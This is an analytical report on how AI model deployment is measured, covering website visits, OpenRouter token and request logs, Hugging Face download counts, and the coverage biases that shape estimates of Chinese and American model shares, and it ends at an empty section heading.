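# Measuring which AI models are deployed, and where

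## What counts as deployment, and which place is meant

Deploying an AI model means running it to do work for someone, such as answering a question in a chat window, sorting a company's invoices or writing code. Training a model, publishing it or storing a copy doesn't count. Nobody has a full record of which models are in use in which countries. Developers know a good deal about their own customers but publish little of it, and a developer that lets anyone download a model can't see how most of the copies are used. Researchers therefore estimate deployment from proxy measures. The main ones are visits to chatbot websites, traffic through intermediaries, downloads, usage data that devices send back to their makers (telemetry), company statements, cloud and network records, and surveys.

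These proxies can differ widely, as they did for the use of Chinese models in August 2025. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that American services drew about 93 percent of visits to the major chatbot sites that month and Chinese services about 6 percent. It also cites a Chinese share of roughly 16 percent on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from other people's software to hundreds of different models. On Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, cumulative downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models in late July, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

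The figures of 6 percent, 16 percent and first place in downloads can all be right because they measure different things. The 6 percent is a share of visits to web pages, and the 16 percent is a share of the text that models processed for OpenRouter's customers. Both describe a single month, while the download figure counts all copies of files downloaded since November 2023. The figures also change quickly. Minevich (2026) reported in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that, a year later, Chinese models carried more than 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic.

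### The path of a request

Suppose a clinic worker types a question into an assistant that drafts letters to patients. The assistant is the product, and its name and maker may differ from those of the model it uses.

The product's own server combines the user's question with standing instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps a form. It then sends all of this through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. The request includes the name of the model to use and a key that identifies the account to bill.

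Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and developers charge by the token. If the worker's question is 40 tokens long and the text wrapped around it is another 1,960, the model reads 2,000 prompt tokens. If it then writes a reply of 500 completion tokens, the request totals 2,500 tokens, of which the worker typed 40.

A request may go from the product straight to the model's developer or to a routing service such as OpenRouter. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the buyer uses one address to reach nearly every major developer's models, switches models by changing one string of text, and pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee. The routing service can log a lot about each request. For *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used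 records of the time, the model, the company that ran it, the token counts, and whether the user cancelled the request or the model had tools to call. They did not have the text itself. A product can also include its name in the request's headers, as the programmer Simon Willison's plug-in for OpenRouter does, and OpenRouter then publishes usage charts for that product.

Inference is running a trained model to produce an output, and the inference host is the company whose machines do this. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer or hosts the developer has licensed. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which put questions to 105 models through OpenRouter, notes that calls to the closed frontier models went to the lab that made them, while calls to open-weight models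 went to one of several third-party hosts. Two requests sent a minute apart to the same open-weight model may therefore run at different companies.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a finance paper that draws on OpenRouter usage, reports that 60 percent of accounts had used at least two models and 70 percent had used at least two providers. Presumably "provider" means the host, and many accounts had reached a single model through several hosts. It can't mean the developer, because anyone who uses models from two developers has used at least two models, so the second figure couldn't be higher than the first.

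The request's path ends in a data centre, which the host may own or rent from a cloud company. The chips there hold the model's weights in memory and generate the answer one token at a time, and the answer returns by the same route.

Many requests never pass through a routing service. When someone types into chatgpt.com, for example, the product, the model and the API all belong to OpenAI. A company that self-hosts, running an open-weight model on hardware it owns or rents, may leave no outside trace except a download made months earlier. Lambert and Brand point out that a large self-hosted deployment can count as one download, and that cloud companies may serve customers from a stored copy.

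| Instrument | Where it sits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | With the user, or the user's employer | People or firms that report using AI |
| Website panels, app data, device telemetry | Between the user and the product | Visits, installations, active devices |
| Routing-service logs | Between the product and the host | Requests, tokens, spending |
| Company disclosures | Inside one developer's products and API | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
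| Cloud records, network traffic, scans | At the host and the data centre | Machines, spending, connections |
| Download counts | Off the path, before the first request | Requests for model files |

Legal definitions place deployment at other points on this path. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful models, archived in AGORA, defines deploying such a model as making it available to a third party, so a model would count even if nobody had used it yet. A developer's use of its own unreleased model would not count, but the law separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessment of internal use. The EU's AI Act instead focuses on the user. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The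 clinic is therefore a deployer, but its worker is not when asking the same assistant about a holiday at home. A register based on California's definition would list releases and one based on the EU's would list organisations, but neither would measure how much work any model does.

### Which model, how much, and where

A usage figure depends on whether "model" means a developer's models, a family, a generation or an exact version, and this often goes unstated. For example, Alibaba is a developer, Qwen is its family of models, and Qwen3 is one generation of that family. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in Qwen3, including one with 0.6 billion parameters and another with 235 billion. A reader who learns that "Qwen3 is in use in Brazil" can therefore infer almost nothing about how capable the model is without knowing the exact version, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507.

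Derivatives, models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another model, are even harder to assign to a country. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model from the American company Meta that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. It had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. Lambert and Brand classify models by the headquarters of the organisation that released them, which makes this one Chinese. An analyst who classified it by its base model could reasonably call it American.

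A product and the model it runs on can come from different companies. The RAND traffic study includes Microsoft's Copilot site among its American services, and its price table lists the model behind Copilot as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A visit to that site counts toward Microsoft when counting products and toward OpenAI when counting models. Both companies are American, so the national totals are the same either way, but a product from one country can also run on a model from another.

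Even a simple ranking depends on such choices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places on OpenRouter. Minevich's top five for that month is also all Chinese, but includes Alibaba and Moonshot instead of Tencent and Z.ai. The two may have looked at different weeks, or one may have combined several versions of a model into a single entry.

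What an instrument counts matters at least as much. The usual candidates are people, requests, tokens, money and copies.

According to Borri and colleagues, 60 percent of OpenRouter accounts had used two or more models and 30 percent had used five or more, so the percentages of accounts using each model add up to far more than 100. It is easy to make the mistake of comparing these percentages with shares of tokens, which always add up to exactly 100. An account is also not the same as a person, since it may belong to one hobbyist or to a company with a million customers.

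Tokens measure the volume of work, and a few heavy users can account for most of it. *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025) includes a chart for his plug-in that shows one small model, Qwen3 14B, at 480 million tokens. Willison thought someone had been running a lot of traffic through it. Token counts also depend on how much text a model generates. Aubakirova and colleagues include in completion tokens the "reasoning" tokens that some models produce while working towards an answer, so a model that reasons at length registers more use than a terse one for the same question.

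Measuring by spending gives yet another result, because prices differ so much. In July 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million prompt tokens and $2.19 per million completion tokens for R1, against $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. Wang and Siler-Evans put Chinese prices generally at a sixth to a quarter of American ones. If every Chinese token on OpenRouter that August had cost a quarter as much as every other token, 16 percent of the tokens would have accounted for about 4.5 percent of the spending, or about 3 percent at a sixth of the price. The real mix of prices was surely messier, but a share of tokens can be several times the corresponding share of spending even when both are measured correctly.

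The number of copies is the least direct measure of use. In the Hugging Face data, a download is any request to the address that serves a model's files. The count therefore includes a person's single download of a model that may go on to serve a whole company, as well as every nightly download by an automated test that serves nobody.

"Where" has several legitimate meanings. Suppose the clinic worker from the path above is in Nairobi, and the letter-drafting assistant comes from a company in Berlin that pays for its OpenRouter account with a German card. OpenRouter passes the request to a host whose servers are in Virginia, and the model is one of Alibaba's Qwen models, from China. A tally by the developer's headquarters, such as the one in *The ATOM Report*, would count this use under China, while a tally by the payer's address would count it under Germany. Cloud records or a network scan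 would show a server in the United States. Only a survey, a website panel or telemetry from the worker's own device would show a user in Kenya. A chart titled "AI use by country" could be based on any of these locations.

Each is also inexact. Aubakirova and colleagues chose the billing address because they found location data in the requests imprecise or anonymised, but they acknowledge that some customers pay through third parties and that a large company's account may pool use from several regions. In the Nairobi case, billing data would put all the Berlin company's users in Germany, wherever they live.

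Classifying developers by the location of their headquarters still requires judgment. *State of AI* counts organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese, a choice that another analyst might not make. Some developers have no real headquarters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025), which traces the history of Hugging Face downloads, puts them in a category called "international/online", which holds 23.8 percent in one of the country rankings.

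### Coverage

Even after people agree on a model, a unit and a place, an instrument records only a fraction of the use they want to measure, called its coverage. Low coverage distorts percentages only if the instrument captures one group of models better than another.

Let *s* be a group's true share of all use. Let *c*1 be the fraction of that group's use that the instrument captures, and *c*2 the fraction it captures of everyone else's. Out of each unit of total use, the instrument records *s*·*c*1 from the group and (1 − *s*)·*c*2 from the rest, so the share that appears in the data is

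observed share = *s*·*c*1 / (*s*·*c*1 + (1 − *s*)·*c*2)

Suppose a group of models has 10 percent of true use, and the instrument captures 10 percent of that group's use and 0.5 percent of the rest. It therefore records 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all use from the group and 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 from the others. The group's observed share is 0.01 / 0.0145, or 69 percent. The group looks dominant even though the data contain no errors, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the estimate.

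The relation is simpler in odds. The true odds here are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by *c*1/*c*2, which is 20, gives 20 to 9, the same 69 percent. Only the ratio of the two coverages matters, so an instrument that captured 90 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other would still turn a true 10 percent into 18. If visits and tokens measured the same thing, which they don't, a threefold difference in relative coverage would be enough to produce the gap between the August 2025 figures of 6 and 16 percent.

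Counts of website visits cover some models better than others. They miss people who run a model on their own machines, and Wang and Siler-Evans expect this to understate the Chinese share, since many Chinese models are open-weight and most of the leading American ones are closed. They also miss API traffic. The API brought in roughly 28 percent of OpenAI's projected revenue at the end of 2024 but about 85 percent of Anthropic's. If revenue is any guide to use, website visits capture a much smaller share of the use of Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's.

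It is hard to tell which way OpenRouter's data are biased, but they probably understate the Chinese share of worldwide use. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, in the academic newsletter of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), puts OpenRouter at about 3 trillion tokens a day, roughly 1 trillion of them from Chinese models. It compares this with 140 trillion a day in China as a whole, about 14 trillion through Google's APIs in late 2025, and about 8.6 trillion at OpenAI in October 2025. The dates don't match and the companies may count tokens differently, so these figures allow only rough estimates. On these figures, OpenRouter handles at most 0.7 percent of the use of Chinese models and at most 9 percent of the use of all others. The 9 percent is surely too high, because the calculation leaves out every non-Chinese developer except Google and OpenAI. Still,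 non-Chinese use would have to be more than twelve times those two companies' combined total for OpenRouter to cover equal shares of Chinese and non-Chinese use.

If the question is instead about use outside China, the 140 trillion no longer counts. SUFE observes that many of the people who use Chinese models on OpenRouter are developers abroad. The platform may well therefore capture a larger part of Chinese models' use outside China than of American models' use, and overstate the Chinese share. Nobody has published a total for the use of Chinese models outside China that would settle whether it does.

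## Token counts from API routing services

The weekly reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones are based on logs from one company, OpenRouter. Because OpenRouter routes requests to models from competing developers, it can count DeepSeek's and OpenAI's tokens in the same table, which neither developer can do. It publishes the counts daily for each exact model version.

### From a request to a published total

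When several companies host the model a customer requests, OpenRouter's software chooses among them using a default rule described in *Provider Routing*, a page of OpenRouter's documentation. The software first sets aside any host that has had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random from the cheapest remaining hosts, weighting each by one divided by the square of its price. In OpenRouter's example, host A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has just had a few outages. A has a weight of 1 and C a weight of 1/9, so the software tries A first nine times out of ten. If A fails, it tries C, then B.

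Customers can override the rule by, for example, asking for the fastest host or listing the hosts they will accept, and business customers can keep the processing inside the EU or the United States. The public totals add up all the hosts' traffic for a model without showing where the machines were. Hosts may also run the same open-weight model at different levels of numerical precision, so even an exact version name may not fully identify what ran. Lower precision saves memory but can make the model's answers worse.

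OpenRouter logs metadata for every request but, apart from some legal and safety exceptions, keeps the text only if the customer agrees. Customers who let OpenRouter use their text get a 1 percent discount.

The public totals come from the metadata. According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the company adds up each model variant's prompt and completion tokens daily, so a free version ranks separately from the paid one. It leaves out requests that a customer keeps private. Its website chart names only the largest models and groups the rest as "Others". Its data feed for programmers lists the top 50 models each day and combines the rest in a single row.

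Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same page of text can come to more tokens with one model than with another. OpenRouter takes each developer's count as reported. The difference matters when two models have similar token counts, but probably not much when one group's count is six times another's.

### The 2025 study

The fullest analysis of these logs is still the December 2025 study by Aubakirova and colleagues. It draws on more than 100 trillion tokens over about two years, but most of the analysis covers the 13 months through November 2025.

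The researchers never saw any text, so OpenRouter sorted the requests by task for them. It drew a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses and sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google service, which returned topic labels such as "Programming" or "Roleplaying Games" with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study dropped labels that scored below 0.5 and merged the rest into about a dozen categories. By this classification, programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens early in 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, while roleplay made up more than half of the tokens that open-weight models processed.

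A thousand characters is only about 250 tokens of English, while the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens and coding prompts routinely passed 20,000. A long prompt usually opens with the product's standing instructions, so the labels probably describe the product better than the task. According to the study, the sample also covered only customers who had opted in for a discount. If so, it leans towards people willing to trade some privacy for a lower bill and is unlikely to include hospitals or banks.

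The study assigned tokens to countries by billing address. The web version, also by Aubakirova and colleagues, gives the United States 47.17 percent of tokens, Singapore 9.21, Germany 7.51 and China 6.01. Singapore has about six million people, so its second place most likely reflects companies that pay from there for users who live elsewhere. The tables are also inconsistent. The United States and Canada together have 49.07 percent in the country table, but all of North America has only 47.22 percent in the continent table. The study describes the rise in Asia's share from 13 to 31 percent as a share of spending in one passage and of "token demand" in another. The country figures are reliable enough to show that more than half of the traffic comes from outside the United States, but they don't support much finer conclusions.

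The study is best known for finding that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Their share averaged about 13.0 percent over the year. Open-weight models from elsewhere averaged 13.7 percent, and closed models from outside China about 70 percent.

That 13 percent is an average of weekly shares, so a quiet week in 2024 counts as much as a busy one in late 2025. The share of the year's tokens was probably higher. In the study's own totals, models from the five largest Chinese open-weight developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot) processed 23.3 trillion tokens. The total for the year was between roughly 100 trillion and 166 trillion. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) provides the upper limit. It reports that every full week since 28 September 2026 has exceeded the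 whole year to November 2025, and the first of those weeks came to about 166 trillion. The Chinese share of the year's tokens was therefore between 14 and 23 percent.

Three of the study's five authors work at OpenRouter and two at a16z, which has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter earns a fee on the traffic it carries, and it has more to sell when customers use many models instead of one. The study concludes that no single model dominates and that customers will keep mixing them. It also calls the platform a "representative lens" on the use of language models, while acknowledging that its data exclude enterprise use outside the platform and self-hosted models. None of this makes the counts wrong. Outsiders can check the totals by model against the public data feed, but they can't check the country figures this way.

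### The weekly figures in 2026

OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and about 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. At the start of that period, none of its nine most-used models was Chinese. By the last week of April 2026, the Chinese models among the most-used had passed the American ones, and they have stayed ahead every week since.

The shares in those comparisons depend on which total is used as the denominator. For the week of 7 to 13 September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total of 127 trillion tokens, with 61.2 trillion for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for American ones. The Chinese share is 48 percent of all tokens, or 74 percent of the 83 trillion attributed to the two countries' models. The article does not attribute the remaining 44 trillion tokens to any group.

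The 44 trillion tokens can't all be from third countries' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone accounted for 18.2 trillion of the American total, which leaves 3.6 trillion for all other American models combined. That is far too little for Claude, Gemini and Grok, but almost exactly what the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had processed in the seven days to 9 September. The national totals evidently cover only the nine or ten models named in the chart, and the 44 trillion are its "Others". 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, states that the sums for a later week are for models in the top ten. In the seven days to 9 September, the top ten included nothing from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot or Alibaba, so the "Others" include many tokens from both American and Chinese models.

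Without the longer list, we can only bound each country's share, because we don't know how the remaining 44 trillion tokens divide. The Chinese share was 48 percent if none of them were Chinese and 83 percent if all of them were. The American share was between 17 and 52 percent. If all of the remainder were American, American models would have led by 65.8 trillion to 61.2 trillion. But about 95 percent of it would have had to be American for them to lead at all, which is unlikely because it includes the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen. Chinese models therefore led in September, but the size of their lead is very uncertain.

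The same calculation works for later weeks. October's figures are from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), a report for the Chinese state-run Global Times that wrongly presents OpenRouter's total as the world's. The mid-November figures are from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and those for the following week are from 刘. The newest are from *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026) by 央广网, the website of China's national radio.

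| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models in the top group | American models in the top group | Possible Chinese share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48–83% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50–89% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53–91% |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 | 66–93% |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 135.4 | 21.3 | 58–91% |

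Chinese models processed more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in each of the four weeks from October on, even if all the unassigned tokens in "Others" are counted as American.

The American column is much less informative. It covers only two or three models at a time, while the unassigned tokens grew from 44 trillion to 78 trillion, so American use could have grown a good deal within that remainder even though the column looks flat. The cut-off also makes the ratios unstable. For the week of 23 to 29 November, EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives American models 13.94 trillion tokens instead of 18.27 trillion. The lower figure is exactly the sum of the week's two largest American models, so the third must have been left out. This raises the ratio of Chinese to American tokens from 9 to 12.

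An analyst with an OpenRouter account could settle most of this by downloading the top-50 list and assigning each model to a country. A few models would still be hard to assign. For example, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December includes Tinsel Alpha in its trending list, with 686 billion tokens in a week, and names its maker only as "stealth".

### Requests and money give a different ranking

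OpenRouter also publishes each developer's share of text requests, and Chinese developers lose their lead by that measure. 央广网 reports that in the most recent week, four American developers handled 46.9 percent of requests and four Chinese developers handled 43.9 percent. The other 9.2 percent could reverse that order, so the result is best treated as a tie. Google came third with 17.6 percent of requests, even though it had no model in the top ten by tokens. Its requests must be shorter or spread over more models, and probably both.

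Tokens have grown much faster than requests because of agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. API keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic sent 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. Over the year, weekly requests grew about sevenfold, from 1.1 billion to 8.16 billion, while tokens grew more than fortyfold. The average request grew from roughly 5,000 tokens to nearly 29,000. Using token counts to measure adoption will therefore overstate its growth by a factor of about six.

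Much of that extra text is repeated. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 20 steps, and adds 1,000 tokens of new material at each. It sends the whole history every time, so it submits 10,000 tokens at the first step, 11,000 at the second and 29,000 at the last. The full run submits 390,000 prompt tokens but contains only 30,000 tokens of distinct text.

Hosts can store their processing of a text in a cache and charge far less when the same text is sent again. According to Yicai Global, these cache reads made up about 90 percent of the volume of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September, at around 0.6 US cents per million tokens. The model processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October. If the proportion and price still held, 36.9 trillion of those were cache reads, more than a fifth of all OpenRouter's tokens that week, and customers paid about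 $220,000 for them. At the average price of $1.94 per million tokens that the 2025 study found for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the same money would have bought about 0.11 trillion tokens.

OpenRouter doesn't publish spending by the developer's country, so outsiders can't compare the 58 percent with a share of spending. Partial data suggest that Chinese models rank lower by spending than by tokens. 刘 reports that writing code to a given design accounted for 16.2 percent of all spending on OpenRouter in late November, and that three of the ten models that earned the most from it were Chinese, compared with seven of the top ten in the same week's token ranking. Similarly, the 2025 study found that Anthropic took more than 60 percent of spending on programming for most of the year.

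The Chinese models in the newest top ten processed 6.4 times as many tokens as the American ones, so the American models earned more if their average price per token was over 6.4 times as high. That seems quite likely given how little cached DeepSeek tokens cost, but it isn't certain, because one of the three American models, Nemotron, was free.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Token counts are the closest measure of the load on data centres, although a cached token takes far less computation than a fresh one. Request counts are closer to the number of times a person or program relied on a model's answer. Spending shows what customers thought the answers were worth.

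### Whose traffic OpenRouter sees

A company that has settled on one closed model has little reason to pay a router's fee, because it can buy directly from the developer, probably at a discount if it is large. OpenAI's own API carried more than eight times OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025. A router is useful every day to a buyer of an open-weight model, because a dozen hosts may compete to serve that model and the router finds the cheapest one that is working. Both incentives raise the share of open-weight models on OpenRouter, and with it the share of Chinese models.

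By contrast, OpenRouter's token counts understate the use of very small open-weight models. Their share of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens fell during 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are the models people most often run on their own machines, so their total use may still have grown.

Free offers distort the ranking in favour of the companies that make them. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, led in the week of 1 December 2025 with 652 billion tokens. xAI had been offering models for free around that time, so the 2025 study left the company out of its chart of programming use. In the week to 7 December 2026, the free Nemotron supplied 4.56 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the total for American models in the top ten. Free use still matters because a heavily used model can do a great deal of damage if it fails. But it is weak evidence of what customers would choose at full price,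 and it may stop when the offer ends.

A few applications can also move the totals. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* lists top apps, counting only public apps that agree to tracking, and one 2026 version put janitorai.com, a site for chatting with fictional characters, first. In the 2025 study, roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens. A handful of such sites may have generated a large part of DeepSeek's volume that year. If so, one site owner changing models would have looked like a shift in the market.

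Tencent's Hy4 flash processed 10.2 trillion tokens in the week of its launch in mid-November, 26.6 trillion the following week, and 8.55 trillion in the seven days to 7 December. Thousands of developers rarely switch models at the same time that quickly. A price change or the departure of one or two big customers is a more likely explanation, but the public data aren't enough to tell which.

### American customers, and a second gateway

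Much of the political interest is in which models American companies use. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese models accounted for roughly 60 percent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in July. It also cites an estimate by the financial site GuruFocus of 63 percent for the first week of that month, compared with less than 10 percent a year earlier.

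If those figures are right, foreign customers alone can't explain the Chinese lead. But the figures don't show that 60 percent of American companies use Chinese models, or that Chinese models do 60 percent of American companies' AI work. All the biases above apply to them, and the effect of price is especially strong. Lindy AI, a start-up that makes assistants, cut its inference costs by 90 percent when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek. If a company moved half of its tokens the same way, Chinese models would account for only about 9 percent of its inference spending.

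Figures have also been published for another gateway, run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and passes its customers' requests on to many models. Open-weight models handled nearly a third of those requests in June 2026, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Some open-weight models are American or European, so the Chinese share was presumably smaller. That is well below OpenRouter's figures, but Vercel's number counts requests, and on OpenRouter too the Chinese share is much smaller by requests than by tokens. The remaining gap could come from the difference in dates, since six months is a long time in this market, or from Vercel's customers, who build websites and may run fewer long agent tasks. The figures for the two gateways point in the same direction but differ in size, which is roughly what one would expect if each gateway serves a different group of developers.

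### Why the series is still useful

Despite its faults, the log records what developers did, so it doesn't depend on what they remember or are willing to admit, as a survey does. It also shows changes quickly, because developers can switch models on OpenRouter without a new contract or account. A better or cheaper model can therefore gain traffic within hours. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about a trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release on 10 September. Amazon's Ergo processed 2.51 trillion in its first week in the rankings.

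Chinese models rose just as quickly, over a longer period. They had between 6 and 13 percent of use on OpenRouter in February 2026, according to a CNBC figure that Chu repeats, and led the chart by the end of April. Companies that buy directly have contracts, security reviews and software built around one supplier, so they would probably switch later, if at all. Some anecdotal evidence supports that order. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai Global that interest in Chinese open-weight models among companies and developers grew markedly faster from May to June, which was just after those models took the lead on OpenRouter.

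Some of those companies will never appear in OpenRouter's totals. In a report that 龙 summarises, UBS describes a large global bank that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own premises to spend less on Claude. If the bank's engineers first tried Qwen through OpenRouter, OpenRouter would have counted only that trial.

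## Download counts for open-weight models

A company needs a copy of an open-weight model's files to run it on its own machines, and Hugging Face is the main place to get one. Its download counts therefore capture some of the self-hosting that OpenRouter's data doesn't cover. But they only show that a computer requested a model, not what anyone did with it afterwards.

### What counts as a download

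Hugging Face keeps each model in its own folder, called a repository. A large model's weights may fill dozens of files, so counting every file would count one download many times. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the servers instead count requests for a marker file, usually config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure.

Download counts include both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details about it. Programs often send a HEAD request to check that their saved copy is current, so a machine that keeps the same copy for a year may add to the count every time the program starts.

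Automated tests add many more downloads. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M as part of its tests, even though hardly anyone uses that model. A software project that ran such tests 300 times a day, each time on a freshly wiped machine, would add about 110,000 downloads a year to the model's count. A company that hosts a model itself may download it only once to serve ten million customers.

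Hugging Face removes some repetition from its dataset counts by treating everything that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its public model counts have no such rule.

The counts can also be too low. A program that fetches the weights without requesting the marker file adds nothing to the count. A participant in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, gave this explanation to a developer whose models seemed to have no users. All-time totals also sometimes fall (see the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). Researchers who calculate monthly downloads by subtracting one total from the next would then get a figure that is too small, or even negative.

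### The ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand set out to measure the language models people currently build on. They track about 1,500 models that take in and produce text, all released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

Hugging Face gave the researchers monthly figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, the researchers' own program has recorded every model's running total each day. They removed suspicious spikes from the older data with a filter based on the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a model's daily downloads. In the usual form of this test, a day is an outlier if its downloads exceed the 75th percentile by more than a set multiple of that range, here 2.5. For example, if a model's 25th and 75th percentiles are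 10,000 and 14,000 downloads, the range is 4,000 and the limit is 24,000.

By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year and the American total about fourfold. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million downloads, or 82 percent of the Chinese total.

Cleaning the data makes a large difference to download counts. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) uses raw public figures and reports more than 500 million downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand, using cleaned data, count only 476 million for the whole Llama family over more than two years.

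However, they applied the filter only to the older data. From August 2025 on, they added unfiltered monthly downloads to the filtered total. The Chinese lead grew from 23 million at the start of that month to 428 million by March 2026, so about 95 percent of it built up without a filter. Spikes affect American models too, but not equally. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025), Lambert and Brand had warned that single outliers of more than 10 million downloads can badly skew the totals, citing a Qwen model as an example. China would probably still lead after filtering, though the size of its lead is much less certain, because in February 2026 Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight major developers combined.

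About 75 percent of downloads were of small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which can run on a good laptop. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models need little computing power, so they appeal both to people with modest hardware and to anyone who needs a model for an automated test, and download counts don't distinguish between these two groups.

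### *Economies of Open Intelligence*

The December 2025 study *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers far more models and cleans the data differently. It uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counts at most one download per user per day for each model. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4 percent of downloads. The remaining 851,000 models are of every kind, including image generators and embedding models, and have 2.2 billion downloads in total.

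Counting each user once a day removes most of the repeat downloads from a busy test system, but a nightly test still adds 365 downloads a year. The researchers therefore also used a rolling window, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that automated processes account for a growing share of a model's downloads as it ages. The window also discards real use, such as downloads by a hospital that still runs a two-year-old model.

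To measure concentration, the study uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = *s*1² + *s*2² + … + *s*n²

If one developer has 60 percent of downloads and two others have 20 percent each, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny developers. Because squaring gives most of the weight to the leaders, the researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all developers, from 0 when they all have the same share to 1 when one has all the downloads.

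Both measures of concentration fell and then began to rise again in 2025. The study gives starting HHI values in 2021 of around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these are presumably swapped, because the United States alone had more than 60 percent of downloads, which would contribute at least 0.36 to the country index.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads, but by 2025 their share was marginal. The share of companies overall fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 percent. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, largely because of DeepSeek and Qwen, which had 14 percent of downloads of models created in the preceding year.

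The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users moved to very large models, while the typical download remained small.

Some of these figures have been misreported. The study covered the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. These lists included 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6 percent to 200 models, apparently because someone mistook the weekly lists for a single list.

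### Four Chinese shares from one site

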